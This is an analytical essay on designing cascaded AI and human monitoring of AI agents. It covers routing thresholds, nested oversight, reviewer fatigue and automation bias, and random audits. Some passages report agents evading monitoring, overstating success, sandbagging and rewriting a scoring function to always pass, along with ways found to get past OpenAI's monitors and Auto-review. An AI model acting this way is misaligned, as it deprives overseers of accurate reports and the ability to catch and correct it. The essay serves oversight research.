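Suppose a small model has an expected quality of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5, while a large one has an expected quality of 0.8 and a cost of 1. Each model's value is its expected quality minus λ times its cost. If λ is 0.1, the small model's value is 0.45 and the large one's is 0.7, so the system goes straight to the large model. If λ is 1, the values are 0 and −0.2, so the system tries the small model first.

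Dekoninck and colleagues also proved that if removing a model from a set would raise the set's value for some question, the best strategy never uses all the models in that set on that question, even alongside other models. This rule resembles the test for adding a tier, but it applies to one case at a time.

The company should therefore let some cases bypass the middle tier. With reviews at $20, the tier pays for itself only where it catches more than about 81% of harmful cases. If it catches 50% of harmful cases in a rare language, flagged cases in that language should go directly to a reviewer who can read it.

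Ordinary thresholds are optimal when only a case's current score helps predict what later tiers will do with it. Otherwise, the gain from cascade routing depends on how well the system can predict each later model's performance. In a test on programming problems with ten models, scored by average quality over a range of budgets, cascade routing scored 54.2, an ordinary threshold cascade 38.5 and routing alone 40.5. But the researchers let the system check each answer against the true tests, so it never had to estimate whether an answer was correct. An improved cascade that couldn't skip models scored 53.2, so most of the gain came from a better rule for when to stop.

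Cascade routing improved on the best alternative by at most 1.2 points on general knowledge and reasoning questions, where the system had only rough estimates of quality. Monitoring seems closer to these questions, because there is rarely an immediate way to check whether a monitor's decision was right. The method also assumes that running another model can't make the final answer worse, but an extra monitoring tier can do so by clearing a harmful case that a reviewer would have caught. A company with few labelled cases would probably do better to keep its tiers in a fixed order, with a few exceptions for kinds of case that a tier is known to handle badly.

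### Overseeing stronger AI in steps

The number of steps also matters when the system under oversight is more capable than its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies nested oversight, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Each step checks a different AI, whereas in a cascade several tiers check the same case, but every step still has to succeed.

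Engels and colleagues measured ability with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent has ten-to-one odds of winning. They gave each model one rating for general ability and separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in a particular game. Adding more steps narrows the ability gap each overseer faces but creates more chances to fail.

Suppose that the strongest AI is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and that the task favours overseers by 400 points when the two sides are equally able. If ability in the task rises point for point with general ability, their formula gives these chances that every step succeeds:

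| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

Four steps are best here, by a small margin. If the task gave overseers no advantage at equal ability, one step would be best, because each step would have at most even odds of success and any extra step would add another chance of failure. The best number of steps therefore depends on the task as well as on the gap in ability.

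To estimate these quantities, the researchers had language models play four games against each other. They then calculated the success rate with the best number of steps when the strongest AI was 400 points above the first overseer. The rate was 51.7% for judging debates, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape control. The debate figure is high partly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

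These rates are estimates from games between models that are now old, and nobody ran the full sequence of steps. Engels and colleagues multiplied the chances of success at each step as though the steps were independent. The true chance of success could be lower than the product if an overseer wrongly approved at one step helped the next system get through, or higher if a later check exposed the earlier mistake.

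## How well does the human tier work in practice?

The calculations so far assumed that the company's reviewers had a fixed detection rate, usually 100% or 80%, whatever was in their queue. In practice, the rate depends partly on the queue. People miss a larger share of harmful cases when those cases are rare, and they tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen. Developers have published a fair amount about how many cases reach people, but much less about how well people judge them.

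### How few cases reach people

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands. It needs permission to do anything outside the sandbox, such as connecting to a website. Users once had to choose between answering every request themselves and removing the restrictions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a third option, in which a separate AI agent answers the requests. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the rules about which actions need approval stay the same.

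Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the results with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, so needed no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Without Auto-review, Codex would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review usually reduces interruptions about 200-fold. If the company in the running example escalated cases to people at the same rate, its reviewers would get 300 a day, well within their capacity of 960.

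The table doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous. OpenAI estimated the detection rate on synthetic cases, because its own traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of damaging actions by an overeager agent, such as weakening security settings. It denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from malicious instructions hidden in material the agent was reading. That figure fell to 90.2% when the test included deletions and tampering with data, but researchers often agreed that the extra cases it allowed were not serious.

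If all seven denied actions were dangerous and the 90.3% rate held in real use, Auto-review would have let through about one dangerous action for every nine it stopped. But some of the seven may have been harmless, and real attacks may be harder to recognise than synthetic ones. People and AI systems trying to break Auto-review misled it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that it isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look routine or do damage without leaving the sandbox.

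OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a language model assesses each session within 30 minutes of its end and alerts staff to suspicious ones. Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many caused by OpenAI staff testing it. No real session reached the highest severity.

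A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. At ten minutes each, one reviewer could read a day's alerts in a little over an hour, though investigating them properly would take much longer. These alerts therefore don't seem to have overloaded OpenAI's human tier, and a lower threshold might have found more. The 30 minutes covers only the monitor's assessment of a session, not the wait before a person reads the alert.

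OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic. The monitor did flag every incident that employees had reported separately. That is reassuring about incidents that employees can notice, but subtler ones are the greater worry.

Other researchers have found misbehaviour far more often. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and severe cases of agents overstating their success in about another 2%. At that rate, 20 million sessions would contain about 400,000 of each. Zhang's definitions and traffic differ from OpenAI's, so OpenAI didn't necessarily miss hundreds of thousands of incidents, but the gap shows how much the reviewers' workload depends on what a developer counts as severe.

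Incomplete monitoring coverage is another limit. IT Brief UK reports that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic was not monitored in March. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, tested the wider system from July and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to those runs for its most capable models.

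### How bad are 3,000 false alarms?

In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that the AI auditors in Hall and Thompson's pilot caught about 98% of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, but raised three false alarms for every two real catches.

Hall and Thompson ran several language models as auditors on agent transcripts that METR (2025) had collected and labelled. People reviewed 2,690 of the 10,919 transcripts in the full collection. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability. In one case that every auditor caught, an agent rewrote the function that scored its work so that the work always passed.

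The sandbagging figure may overstate performance in real use. METR found no natural examples of severe sandbagging, so it told a model to underperform and then edited mentions of the instruction out of the model's written reasoning. METR warns that examples made this way are often obvious. In its tests, auditors needed to see the reasoning to detect sandbagging well, but they could usually detect reward hacking from the agent's code.

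With 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches, precision is 40%. That is much higher than in the company's queue, where 0.9% of flagged cases are harmful before the middle tier and 14.6% after it. Reviewing all 5,000 cases would take the company's twenty reviewers just over five working days if each case took only ten minutes.

The ratio of false alarms to catches depends on how common misbehaviour is. An auditor with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has 40% precision when about 3.3% of sessions contain misbehaviour. In the running example, where only 0.01% of cases are harmful, the same auditor would catch 98 a day and raise about 50,000 false alarms, or roughly 510 for each catch. Reviewers would have to read about a million false alarms to get 2,000 catches. METR says that the frequencies in its collection are not meaningful base rates, so there is no reason to expect the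 3,000-to-2,000 ratio to hold in another system.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where catching nearly every case is essential, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. A company could still use such an auditor as a middle tier if it set a stricter threshold and measured how many harmful cases were missed as a result.

Human reviewers aren't always better than the AI auditors they supervise. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) compared the two on transcripts of research that an AI had sabotaged in 33 ways. Three to six people audited each transcript, and together they at least partly identified 17 of the 33. Two AI models each reached 17 as well, with two audits per transcript. With half credit for partial answers, people scored 47.0% and the models 42.4% and 45.5%. Even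 with several auditors combined, the human score is not far above 40%, the detection rate below which a $20 review isn't worth buying in the running example.

Difficult cases also take time. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher describes an AI reviewer's comment on the researcher's own code that looked wrong at first. The researcher needed an hour of close study to see that the comment was right. A reviewer with ten minutes to check someone else's code would probably have dismissed it.

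### People miss what they rarely see

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people overlook more targets when targets are rare. They asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task designed to resemble baggage screening. They varied how often tools appeared but kept the pictures equally difficult.

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed |
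|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, volunteers got into the habit of answering "no" quickly, often before they had searched long enough to find one. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that in many of the misses, people had answered "no" by accident. Most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Wolfe and colleagues replied the same year, in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, using harder pictures of X-rayed bags. People still missed more targets when targets were rare. They could tell targets from other objects as well as when targets were common, but wanted more evidence before they answered "yes".

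Some adjustment of this kind is sensible, because a suspicious detail is less likely to mean harm when only one case in a hundred is harmful than when half are. But if missing a harmful case is 200 times as bad as wrongly stopping a harmless one, a reviewer should stop a case on fairly weak evidence. Long experience of harmless cases pushes her towards demanding strong evidence instead.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known diagnoses to the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

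Reading an agent's transcript is different from searching a picture, and the closest evidence comes from a study of email. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock had people sort emails, some of which were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they were more common.

If the company's reviewers behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, the middle tier would be more useful than the earlier calculation suggested. Suppose that a reviewer must confirm each case before it is stopped, because stopping it is so disruptive, and that the company has enough reviewers for the queue with or without the middle tier. Without the tier, reviewers would receive 10,094 cases, 95 of them harmful, and catch about 70% of the harmful ones, or 66. With it, they would receive 585 cases, 85.5 of them harmful. Harmful cases would then be more common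 than the tools in Wolfe's 10% condition, so reviewers might catch at least 84% of them, or about 72. The system would then catch about five more harmful cases, even though the middle tier would miss 9.5.

The exact figures can't be relied on because they come from pictures. But the direction of the effect matters when a developer sets an escalation threshold, because adding many low-risk cases to a queue may lower the detection rate for the other cases. Chow's rule doesn't account for this, since it applies the same penalty for review to each case regardless of the other cases in the queue.

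### Approving by habit and agreeing with the machine

Reviewers can also stop considering each case. Trębacz and colleagues cite approval fatigue as one reason for building Auto-review. Some Codex users turned off the restrictions to escape the constant approval requests, and a sizable minority at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. Others approved commands without fully understanding them.

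OpenAI measured Auto-review's 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had approved. The result shows that Auto-review rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but it is weak evidence that the approved actions were safe if some of those users were approving out of habit.

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million security warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users continued past 70% of warnings about a site's encryption certificate, which are usually false alarms, but past fewer than a quarter of warnings about malware or phishing, which are usually right. People clearly weren't ignoring every warning, though the two kinds of warning also looked different, so false alarm rates may not explain the whole gap.

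The number of alerts matters too. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied computer reminders given to primary care clinicians and found that with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. This is a reason for a monitoring company to combine related alerts from one agent session into a single case, so that reviewers don't get used to clearing repeated alerts about, for example, the same blocked command.

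A reviewer who sees a machine's verdict first may also adopt it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after showing them suggestions they believed came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
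| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. A company whose reviewers reacted this way would often pay $20 for a review that only repeated the lower tier's verdict. The human tier's errors would then be strongly correlated with those of the tier below, even if people and machines would have made quite different mistakes on their own.

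Replacing the human reviewer with another AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), AI auditors examined the work of chains of AI agents after being told that there might be nothing wrong. Their verdicts depended more on whether an earlier agent had complained than on whether the complaint was true. They blamed an agent 62.6% of the time when an earlier agent had raised a false alarm about sound work, but only 40.4% of the time when the work really was defective.

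Asking reviewers to record a provisional judgement before they see the checker's score would make their judgement more independent of it. It would also slow them down, because they could no longer go straight to the passage the checker flagged. One compromise is to show the flagged passage immediately and the score only after they record their judgement. The flag would still influence where reviewers look, so the company would have to test whether they start missing harm elsewhere in the transcript.

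### Why attention costs more when errors are rare

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that the difficulty is partly one of pay. The school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, summarises their "human-AI contracting paradox": as an AI system improves, the person checking it finds errors less often, and the firm has to pay more to keep that person attentive.

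A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm can't observe how carefully a reviewer reads, and the most it can do after discovering a missed error is to withhold her pay for that case. Let careful reading cost her an effort worth e, and let an error be present with probability p. If she approves everything unread, she loses her pay w with probability p. If she reads carefully, she always keeps it but spends e. She will read carefully only if

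w ≥ e / p.

Halving the share of harmful cases in a queue doubles what the company must pay reviewers to read carefully. Suppose reviewers value the effort of careful reading at $2 a case and would otherwise clear everything. Where 0.9% of cases are harmful, the company would have to pay about $213 a case to make carelessness unprofitable. In the queue after the middle tier, where 14.6% are harmful, it would have to pay about $14. These figures assume that every missed case comes to light. If only one in ten does, both are ten times as high.

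The company could instead pay a bonus for each harmful case a reviewer finds. A bonus of $213 would cost only about $2 per case on average in the first queue. But a reviewer could earn it by stopping every case without reading it, so the company would need to charge her for wrongful stops. Her income would also depend heavily on whether a harmful case reached her that week.

Bastani and Cachon write that a firm might respond by using less AI, by letting the AI work unsupervised and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system because people stay more alert when they supervise it. The last option seems a poor choice for safety monitoring, where the company is trying to prevent failures. They also find that oversight costs less when the AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to concentrate. A good routing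 rule also helps reviewers concentrate on the right cases, by giving them a short queue in which errors are fairly common.

Most reviewers don't calculate whether to pay attention, and many care about doing the work well. Knowledge at Wharton's summary warns against relying on professional norms alone, and the screening studies support that caution. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues had strong professional reasons to look carefully, but the rarity of positive cases still affected them.

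### Planting known cases

If reviewers become less alert because harmful cases are rare, the company can plant some to make them more common. Airport X-ray machines already do this. They insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and immediately show the screener whether she spotted them.

Wolfe and colleagues tested a related method in their 2007 paper, after several other attempts to make people less reluctant to answer "yes" had failed. They gave people a short period of practice in which targets were common and people learned after every picture whether they had been right. This worked, and people stayed more willing to answer "yes" for a while after targets became rare and the feedback stopped. Such practice is quick with pictures, which take seconds each, but ten transcripts at ten minutes each would take more than a fifth of a reviewer's day.

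Scattering planted cases through the queue takes up less of each day. Suppose the company has no middle tier, and its reviewers read 960 randomly chosen flagged cases a day. Replacing 88 of these with planted harmful cases raises the harmful share from 0.9% to 10%. Reviewers then see about 8.2 real harmful cases a day instead of nine. But if their detection rate rises from 70% to 84%, as it did with Wolfe's pictures, they catch 6.9 real harmful cases a day instead of 6.3.

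An improvement of about half a case a day is small and uncertain. Planting cases may be more useful for measurement and for reducing the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive. The company always learns when a reviewer misses a planted case, so in the simple model that pay would fall to about $22 a case even if no other miss ever came to light.

Each reviewer would also see between four and five planted cases a day, or about fifty in eleven or twelve working days. If she caught forty of them, her true detection rate on such cases would probably be between 66% and 90%. Real harmful cases would accumulate far more slowly, and the company would have to identify them before it could use them to measure her detection rate.

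Planted cases test reviewers only on attacks their designers thought of. If the company writes them all in the same style, reviewers will learn the style and look alert while missing real attacks. It should build them from real incidents where it can, change them often, and hide them in sessions as long and dull as real ones. It also needs to make sure that stopping a planted case doesn't suspend a real customer.

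### A randomised trial of routing by risk

The best evidence on routing work to people comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI system marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

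Lång and colleagues published interim results in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023, covering the first 80,000 women. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard group, and the share of healthy women called back was 1.5% in both.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment.

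| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening detected more cancers with fewer readings, a striking result for a system with too few experts. Interval cancers fell by about 12%, but chance could explain that reduction.

The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, with only 11 fewer interval cancers. The AI group had 65 more cancers in total, although the groups were similar to begin with. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found later without AI, and some might never have caused harm. Similarly, if a company changes its monitoring procedure and reviewers then stop more borderline cases, its measured detection rate can rise even if it prevents hardly any more serious harm.

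The trial also can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks on the images. Radiologists may have found more cancers because two people read the riskiest mammograms, because the software marked the right spot, or both. A company that copied only the routing might not get the whole improvement.

About 0.8% of the women in the AI group had a cancer found at screening or between screenings, which is close to the 0.9% of cases flagged by the company's cheap checker that are harmful. The trial is therefore more comparable to the flagged queue than to all 1,000,000 cases. But a radiologist read every mammogram, even those with the lowest scores. The trial tested how to allocate a second reader, so it doesn't support clearing cases that no person has read, as the company does with more than 99.9% of its traffic.

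The company could use second readers too. Suppose again that a person must confirm every stop, and that reviewers catch 80% of harmful cases and never stop a harmless one. After the middle tier, they read 585 cases, stop 68 and clear 517, of which 17 are harmful. The company has 375 reviews to spare each day. If it used them for second readings of randomly chosen cleared cases, and the second reader erred independently of the first, it would catch about ten more harmful cases. That would prevent nearly $100,000 of harm for $7,500, and choosing the cases with the highest scores should prevent even more. The gain would probably be smaller if the second reader could see that a colleague had already cleared the case.

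Two other differences make monitoring harder than cancer screening. An attacker who learned that low-scoring cases receive less attention would try to get a low score, which a tumour doesn't do. Most cancers that radiologists miss eventually cause symptoms, so the Swedish researchers could find interval cancers in medical records, but a company has no such record of the harmful cases its checkers and reviewers let through.

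## How can mistakes be found among cases that nobody reviewed?

In the running example, the cheap checker passes 989,906 cases a day, five of them harmful, and no reviewer sees any of them. If perfect reviewers read everything the checker flags, they find 95 harmful cases. The checker caught all 95, so its detection rate looks like 100% when it is really 95%. If attackers found a phrasing that cut the true rate to 50%, reviewers would find 50 harmful cases, and the rate would still look like 100%.

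*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether he would have returned for trial, so the known outcomes don't come from a random sample of defendants. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that a diagnostic test's measured accuracy can be wrong if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients.

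Retraining can entrench the checker's mistakes. Suppose the checker passes malicious instructions written in an obscure programming language. If the company trains the next checker only on reviewed cases, the training data contain no examples of this attack, and the new checker's scores for it are guesses based on other cases. If the company also adds the cases that the old checker passed and labels them harmless, it trains the new checker to pass the attack.

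Giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of case can correct a skewed sample, but only if every kind has some chance of being labeled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this condition rarely holds, because the cases that people find easiest to dismiss are never labeled. A judge may also act on information missing from the records, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then only narrow the answer to a range.

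A monitoring company is better placed than a court because its software escalates cases by a recorded score, so the company knows exactly why each case went unread. It still has no labels for the cases it passed, but it can get some from *random audits*, which review a random sample of the cases that no tier flagged.

### Can a system learn without random audits?

Research on online selective classification studies systems that receive the true answer only when they decline to decide. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) considers a hospital that can either pay to test a patient or predict whether she is sick. The method tests patients whose estimated risk is near one half, and it tests more of them while its estimates are uncertain. With high probability, the running error rate stays below a chosen limit throughout. The method needs more tests than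 a hospital that knew the true risks would, and the number of extra tests grows with the square root of the number of patients, so four times as many patients need about twice as many extra tests.

The method can leave low-risk patients untested because it assumes that one formula links every patient's features to her risk, so results from borderline patients reveal the risk of the others. A new kind of attack may not fit a formula learned from old ones. KL-PBD's pessimistic estimates and OLBACID's separate learning queue similarly help only with kinds of case that the system can already tell apart.

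### What a clean audit can show

Suppose reviewers audit 100 randomly chosen passed cases a day. Each audit has about a 1 in 198,000 chance of finding a harmful case, so they would find one about every 5.4 years.

After a month, the company would probably have 3,000 clean audits. But if one passed case in 1,000 were harmful, 3,000 audits would still all be clean about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the company could therefore conclude only that the checker missed no more than about 990 harmful cases a day. A checker that missed 990 harmful cases and caught 95 would have a detection rate below 9%.

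This limit is inversely proportional to the number of clean audits. Lowering it to ten misses a day would take about 297,000 clean audits, which would occupy all twenty reviewers for 309 days. If there were actually five misses a day, the chance of all those audits being clean would be only about 22%.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the general rule. To estimate a detection rate d with a standard error of w from randomly drawn traffic, a company needs about

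d(1 − d) / (w²π)

labelled cases, where π is the base rate. For a detection rate of 95% and a standard error of one percentage point, that is about 4.75 million cases in the running example. Estimating the checker's overall accuracy equally precisely would take only about 100, because that formula has no base rate in it.

A company learns much more from audits when mistakes are common. In *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009) drew about 1,000 car insurance claims that nobody had suspected at a large European insurer, and 55 showed some sign of fraud. The same number of audits in the running example would have about a 0.5% chance of finding anything.

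Reviewers' mistakes can also badly distort the result. If they wrongly call one harmless case in 1,000 harmful, they will report almost 200 false finds for every real one, and the company will think its checker misses about 1,000 cases a day. A second reviewer should therefore check every find. Reviewers may also overlook real harm, since people miss more targets when targets are rare, and harmful cases are very rare in this sample. Mixing the audited cases unmarked into the ordinary queue would at least keep reviewers from expecting them all to be harmless.

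### Looking where misses are more likely

The company can improve its chances by running a second cheap checker on everything the first one passed. At the price Li reports for Jev, that would cost about $32 a day. Suppose the second checker flags 10,000 of the passed cases, including four of the five harmful ones. Only one harmful case would then be left among the remaining 979,906.

If reviewers audit 50 cases from each group every day, each disagreement between the checkers has a 1 in 200 chance of being read, and each of the other cases has a chance of about 1 in 19,600. A harmful case found among the disagreements therefore counts as 200 cases, and one found among the rest counts as about 19,600. The estimated number of misses per day is

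(1 / number of days) × the sum of 1/p over the harmful cases found,

where p is the chance that the company would audit that case on the day it arrived. Statisticians call this a Horvitz–Thompson estimate. It is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, however unevenly the company samples, as long as p is known and never zero. If the company ignored the weights and applied the share of harmful cases in its audits to all passed traffic, it would estimate about 198 misses a day instead of five.

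Auditors can also look for misses among cases that scored just below the first checker's threshold. The table assumes that three of the five misses are among the 20,000 highest-scoring passed cases.

| 100 audits a day | Average time to find a harmful case | Standard error of estimated daily misses after a year |
|---|---|---|
| All drawn at random | 5.4 years | 11.6 |
| 15 just below the threshold, 85 from the rest | 412 days | 8.6 |
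| 17 disagreements, 83 from the rest | 145 days | 6.2 |
| 50 disagreements, 50 from the rest | 50 days | 7.5 |
| 90 disagreements, 10 from the rest | 28 days | 16.4 |

Finding missed cases and estimating how many there are require different samples. Auditing mostly disagreements finds harmful cases fastest but provides little information about the other 979,906 cases, which is why the last row has the largest standard error. Disagreements are also more useful here than near-threshold scores for choosing which cases to audit, because the scores come from the same checker whose mistakes the company is trying to find. If reviewers sampled mostly near the threshold, they would be least likely to see a harmful case that the checker had scored near zero.

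Even the smallest standard error in the table is larger than the true number of misses. With 50 audits from each group, the company would typically find about seven harmful cases a year among the disagreements and none among the rest, and would estimate four misses a day. In about one year in 54, reviewers would find a harmful case among the rest, and the estimate would jump by 54 misses a day. The company would learn more by reporting the groups separately. After a typical year, it could report about four misses a day among the disagreements, give or take 1.5, and fewer than about 160 a day among the rest.

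More elaborate methods adjust the sampling further. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) divides cases into groups and samples likely mistakes more heavily within each group. The grouping protects against badly calibrated scores. Marchant and Rubinstein's method labels cases in batches and uses the results of each batch to adjust where it samples next. It matched or beat four other methods on six of seven test problems. In monitoring, there would be little information to guide these adjustments if reviewers found only one harmful case every 50 days.

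### How much reviewer time should audits get?

Audits prevent very little harm directly. A $20 review of a randomly chosen passed case avoids about five cents of expected loss, and a review of a disagreement avoids about $4. Neither is worthwhile under Chow's rule, because the review costs more than the loss it avoids. Audits are justified because they give early warning of a change that the company would otherwise miss.

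Suppose that once a year attackers find a phrasing that lowers the checker's detection rate from 95% to 50%, which costs the company an extra $450,000 a day until an audit reveals it. Suppose also that the second checker still flags four-fifths of the misses, so the 10,000 disagreements now include 40 harmful cases. With n audits of disagreements a day, reviewers find one of these after about 250/n days. The yearly cost is then

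$112,500,000 / n + $7,300n,

where the first term is the harm before discovery and the second is the cost of the audits. It is lowest at about 124 audits a day, or 13% of the reviewers' time. If each audit displaced a review worth $100, the best number would be about 56. Because it depends on the square root of the expected damage, it would fall only from 124 to 39 if such attacks came once in ten years instead of every year.

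This calculation assumes that finding one example is enough to identify and fix the problem. It also assumes that the second checker flags what the first one misses. If the new phrasing got past both, auditing 50 of the remaining cases a day would take more than a year, on average, to find an example.

The US Internal Revenue Service similarly audits suspicious returns to recover money and, separately, a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax people underpay. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used records from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one set of 600 audits a year could serve both purposes.

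| Selection method | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Lottery weighted by predicted underpayment | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The differences in tax recovered among the first three methods are within the margin of error, so adding some randomness lost little or no revenue. The weighted lottery groups returns by predicted underpayment, draws groups with higher predictions more often, and picks a return at random within the chosen group. Reweighting removes the bias from this uneven sampling, but the estimate varies about twice as much between runs as one from an entirely random sample. A monitoring company would find far fewer mistakes with the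 same number of random audits, because only one passed case in 198,000 is harmful, whereas 47% of randomly chosen returns in this test led to an adjustment of at least $200.

A fixed daily quota of audits can waste reviewers' time. Lykouris and Weng (2024), who introduced BACID in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, warn that setting aside reviewers for labelling can do this when traffic fluctuates. The company could instead set a small daily minimum and add audits whenever the queue is short, as long as it records each case's chance of being selected. It should meet the minimum even on busy days, because a surge in cases may be part of an attack.

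New customers and newly deployed agents probably deserve more audits than established ones. *Preliminary Investigations for Better Monitoring* (2018) models an insurer that deals repeatedly with the same car repairers. Suppose that dishonest repairers submit invalid claims half the time, honest ones do so 5% of the time by mistake, and an audit costs a fifth of a claim. If the insurer considers only the present, it should audit repairers who are at least 33% likely to be dishonest. If it can also use what it learns in one later period, the threshold should fall to 26% when that period matters as much as the present, and to 15% when it matters five times as much. The extra audits lose money at first but show the insurer which repairers to watch.

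### Why should audits be unpredictable?

The calculations so far assume that harmful cases arrive regardless of the routing rule. But customers may respond to the rule, and so may AI agents if their behaviour depends on how likely it is to be checked. Economists study this with *inspection games*, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection.

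Suppose that breaking the rule gains someone g if nobody inspects the case and costs her F if somebody does. If the chance of inspection is q, she will comply when

q > g / (g + F).

If a person gains $500 by breaking a rule when nobody inspects her case and loses $4,500 when someone does, any chance of inspection above 10% is enough to deter her. Inspecting every case would cost almost ten times as much and deter her no better. But if the inspector always checks the same tenth of cases and she can tell which they are, she has no reason to comply in the rest. Mookherjee and Png proved in 1989, in a more general model of auditing, that random audits do better than a fixed rule.

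Insurers nevertheless use fixed thresholds, investigating claims that show enough warning signs and paying the rest. Dionne and colleagues explain that this can still be optimal because claimants can't fully control which warning signs the insurer will see, so a fixed threshold works like a lottery to them. A threshold remains the best rule even if some claimants can hide some of the signs, as long as the signs stay informative. In monitoring, random audits matter more when the monitored party can better predict its own score.

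Deterrence can also justify reviews that don't pay for themselves. At the European insurer, an investigation cost €280 and the average claim was €1,284, so an investigation paid for itself only if the chance of fraud was above 22%. Dionne and colleagues show that the insurer may do better with a lower threshold because the extra investigations discourage other people from making false claims. They conclude that the investigation unit shouldn't operate as a profit centre. They also warn that a flat bonus for each fraud caught would lead investigators to neglect claims where they were less likely to catch fraud. A monitoring company that judged reviewers by how many harmful cases they found would likewise discourage them from doing audits.

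The company also has to keep auditing after deterrence has worked, even when the audits find little and look wasteful. The Internal Revenue Service's random sample has been shrinking, and Henderson and colleagues report pressure to cut it further.

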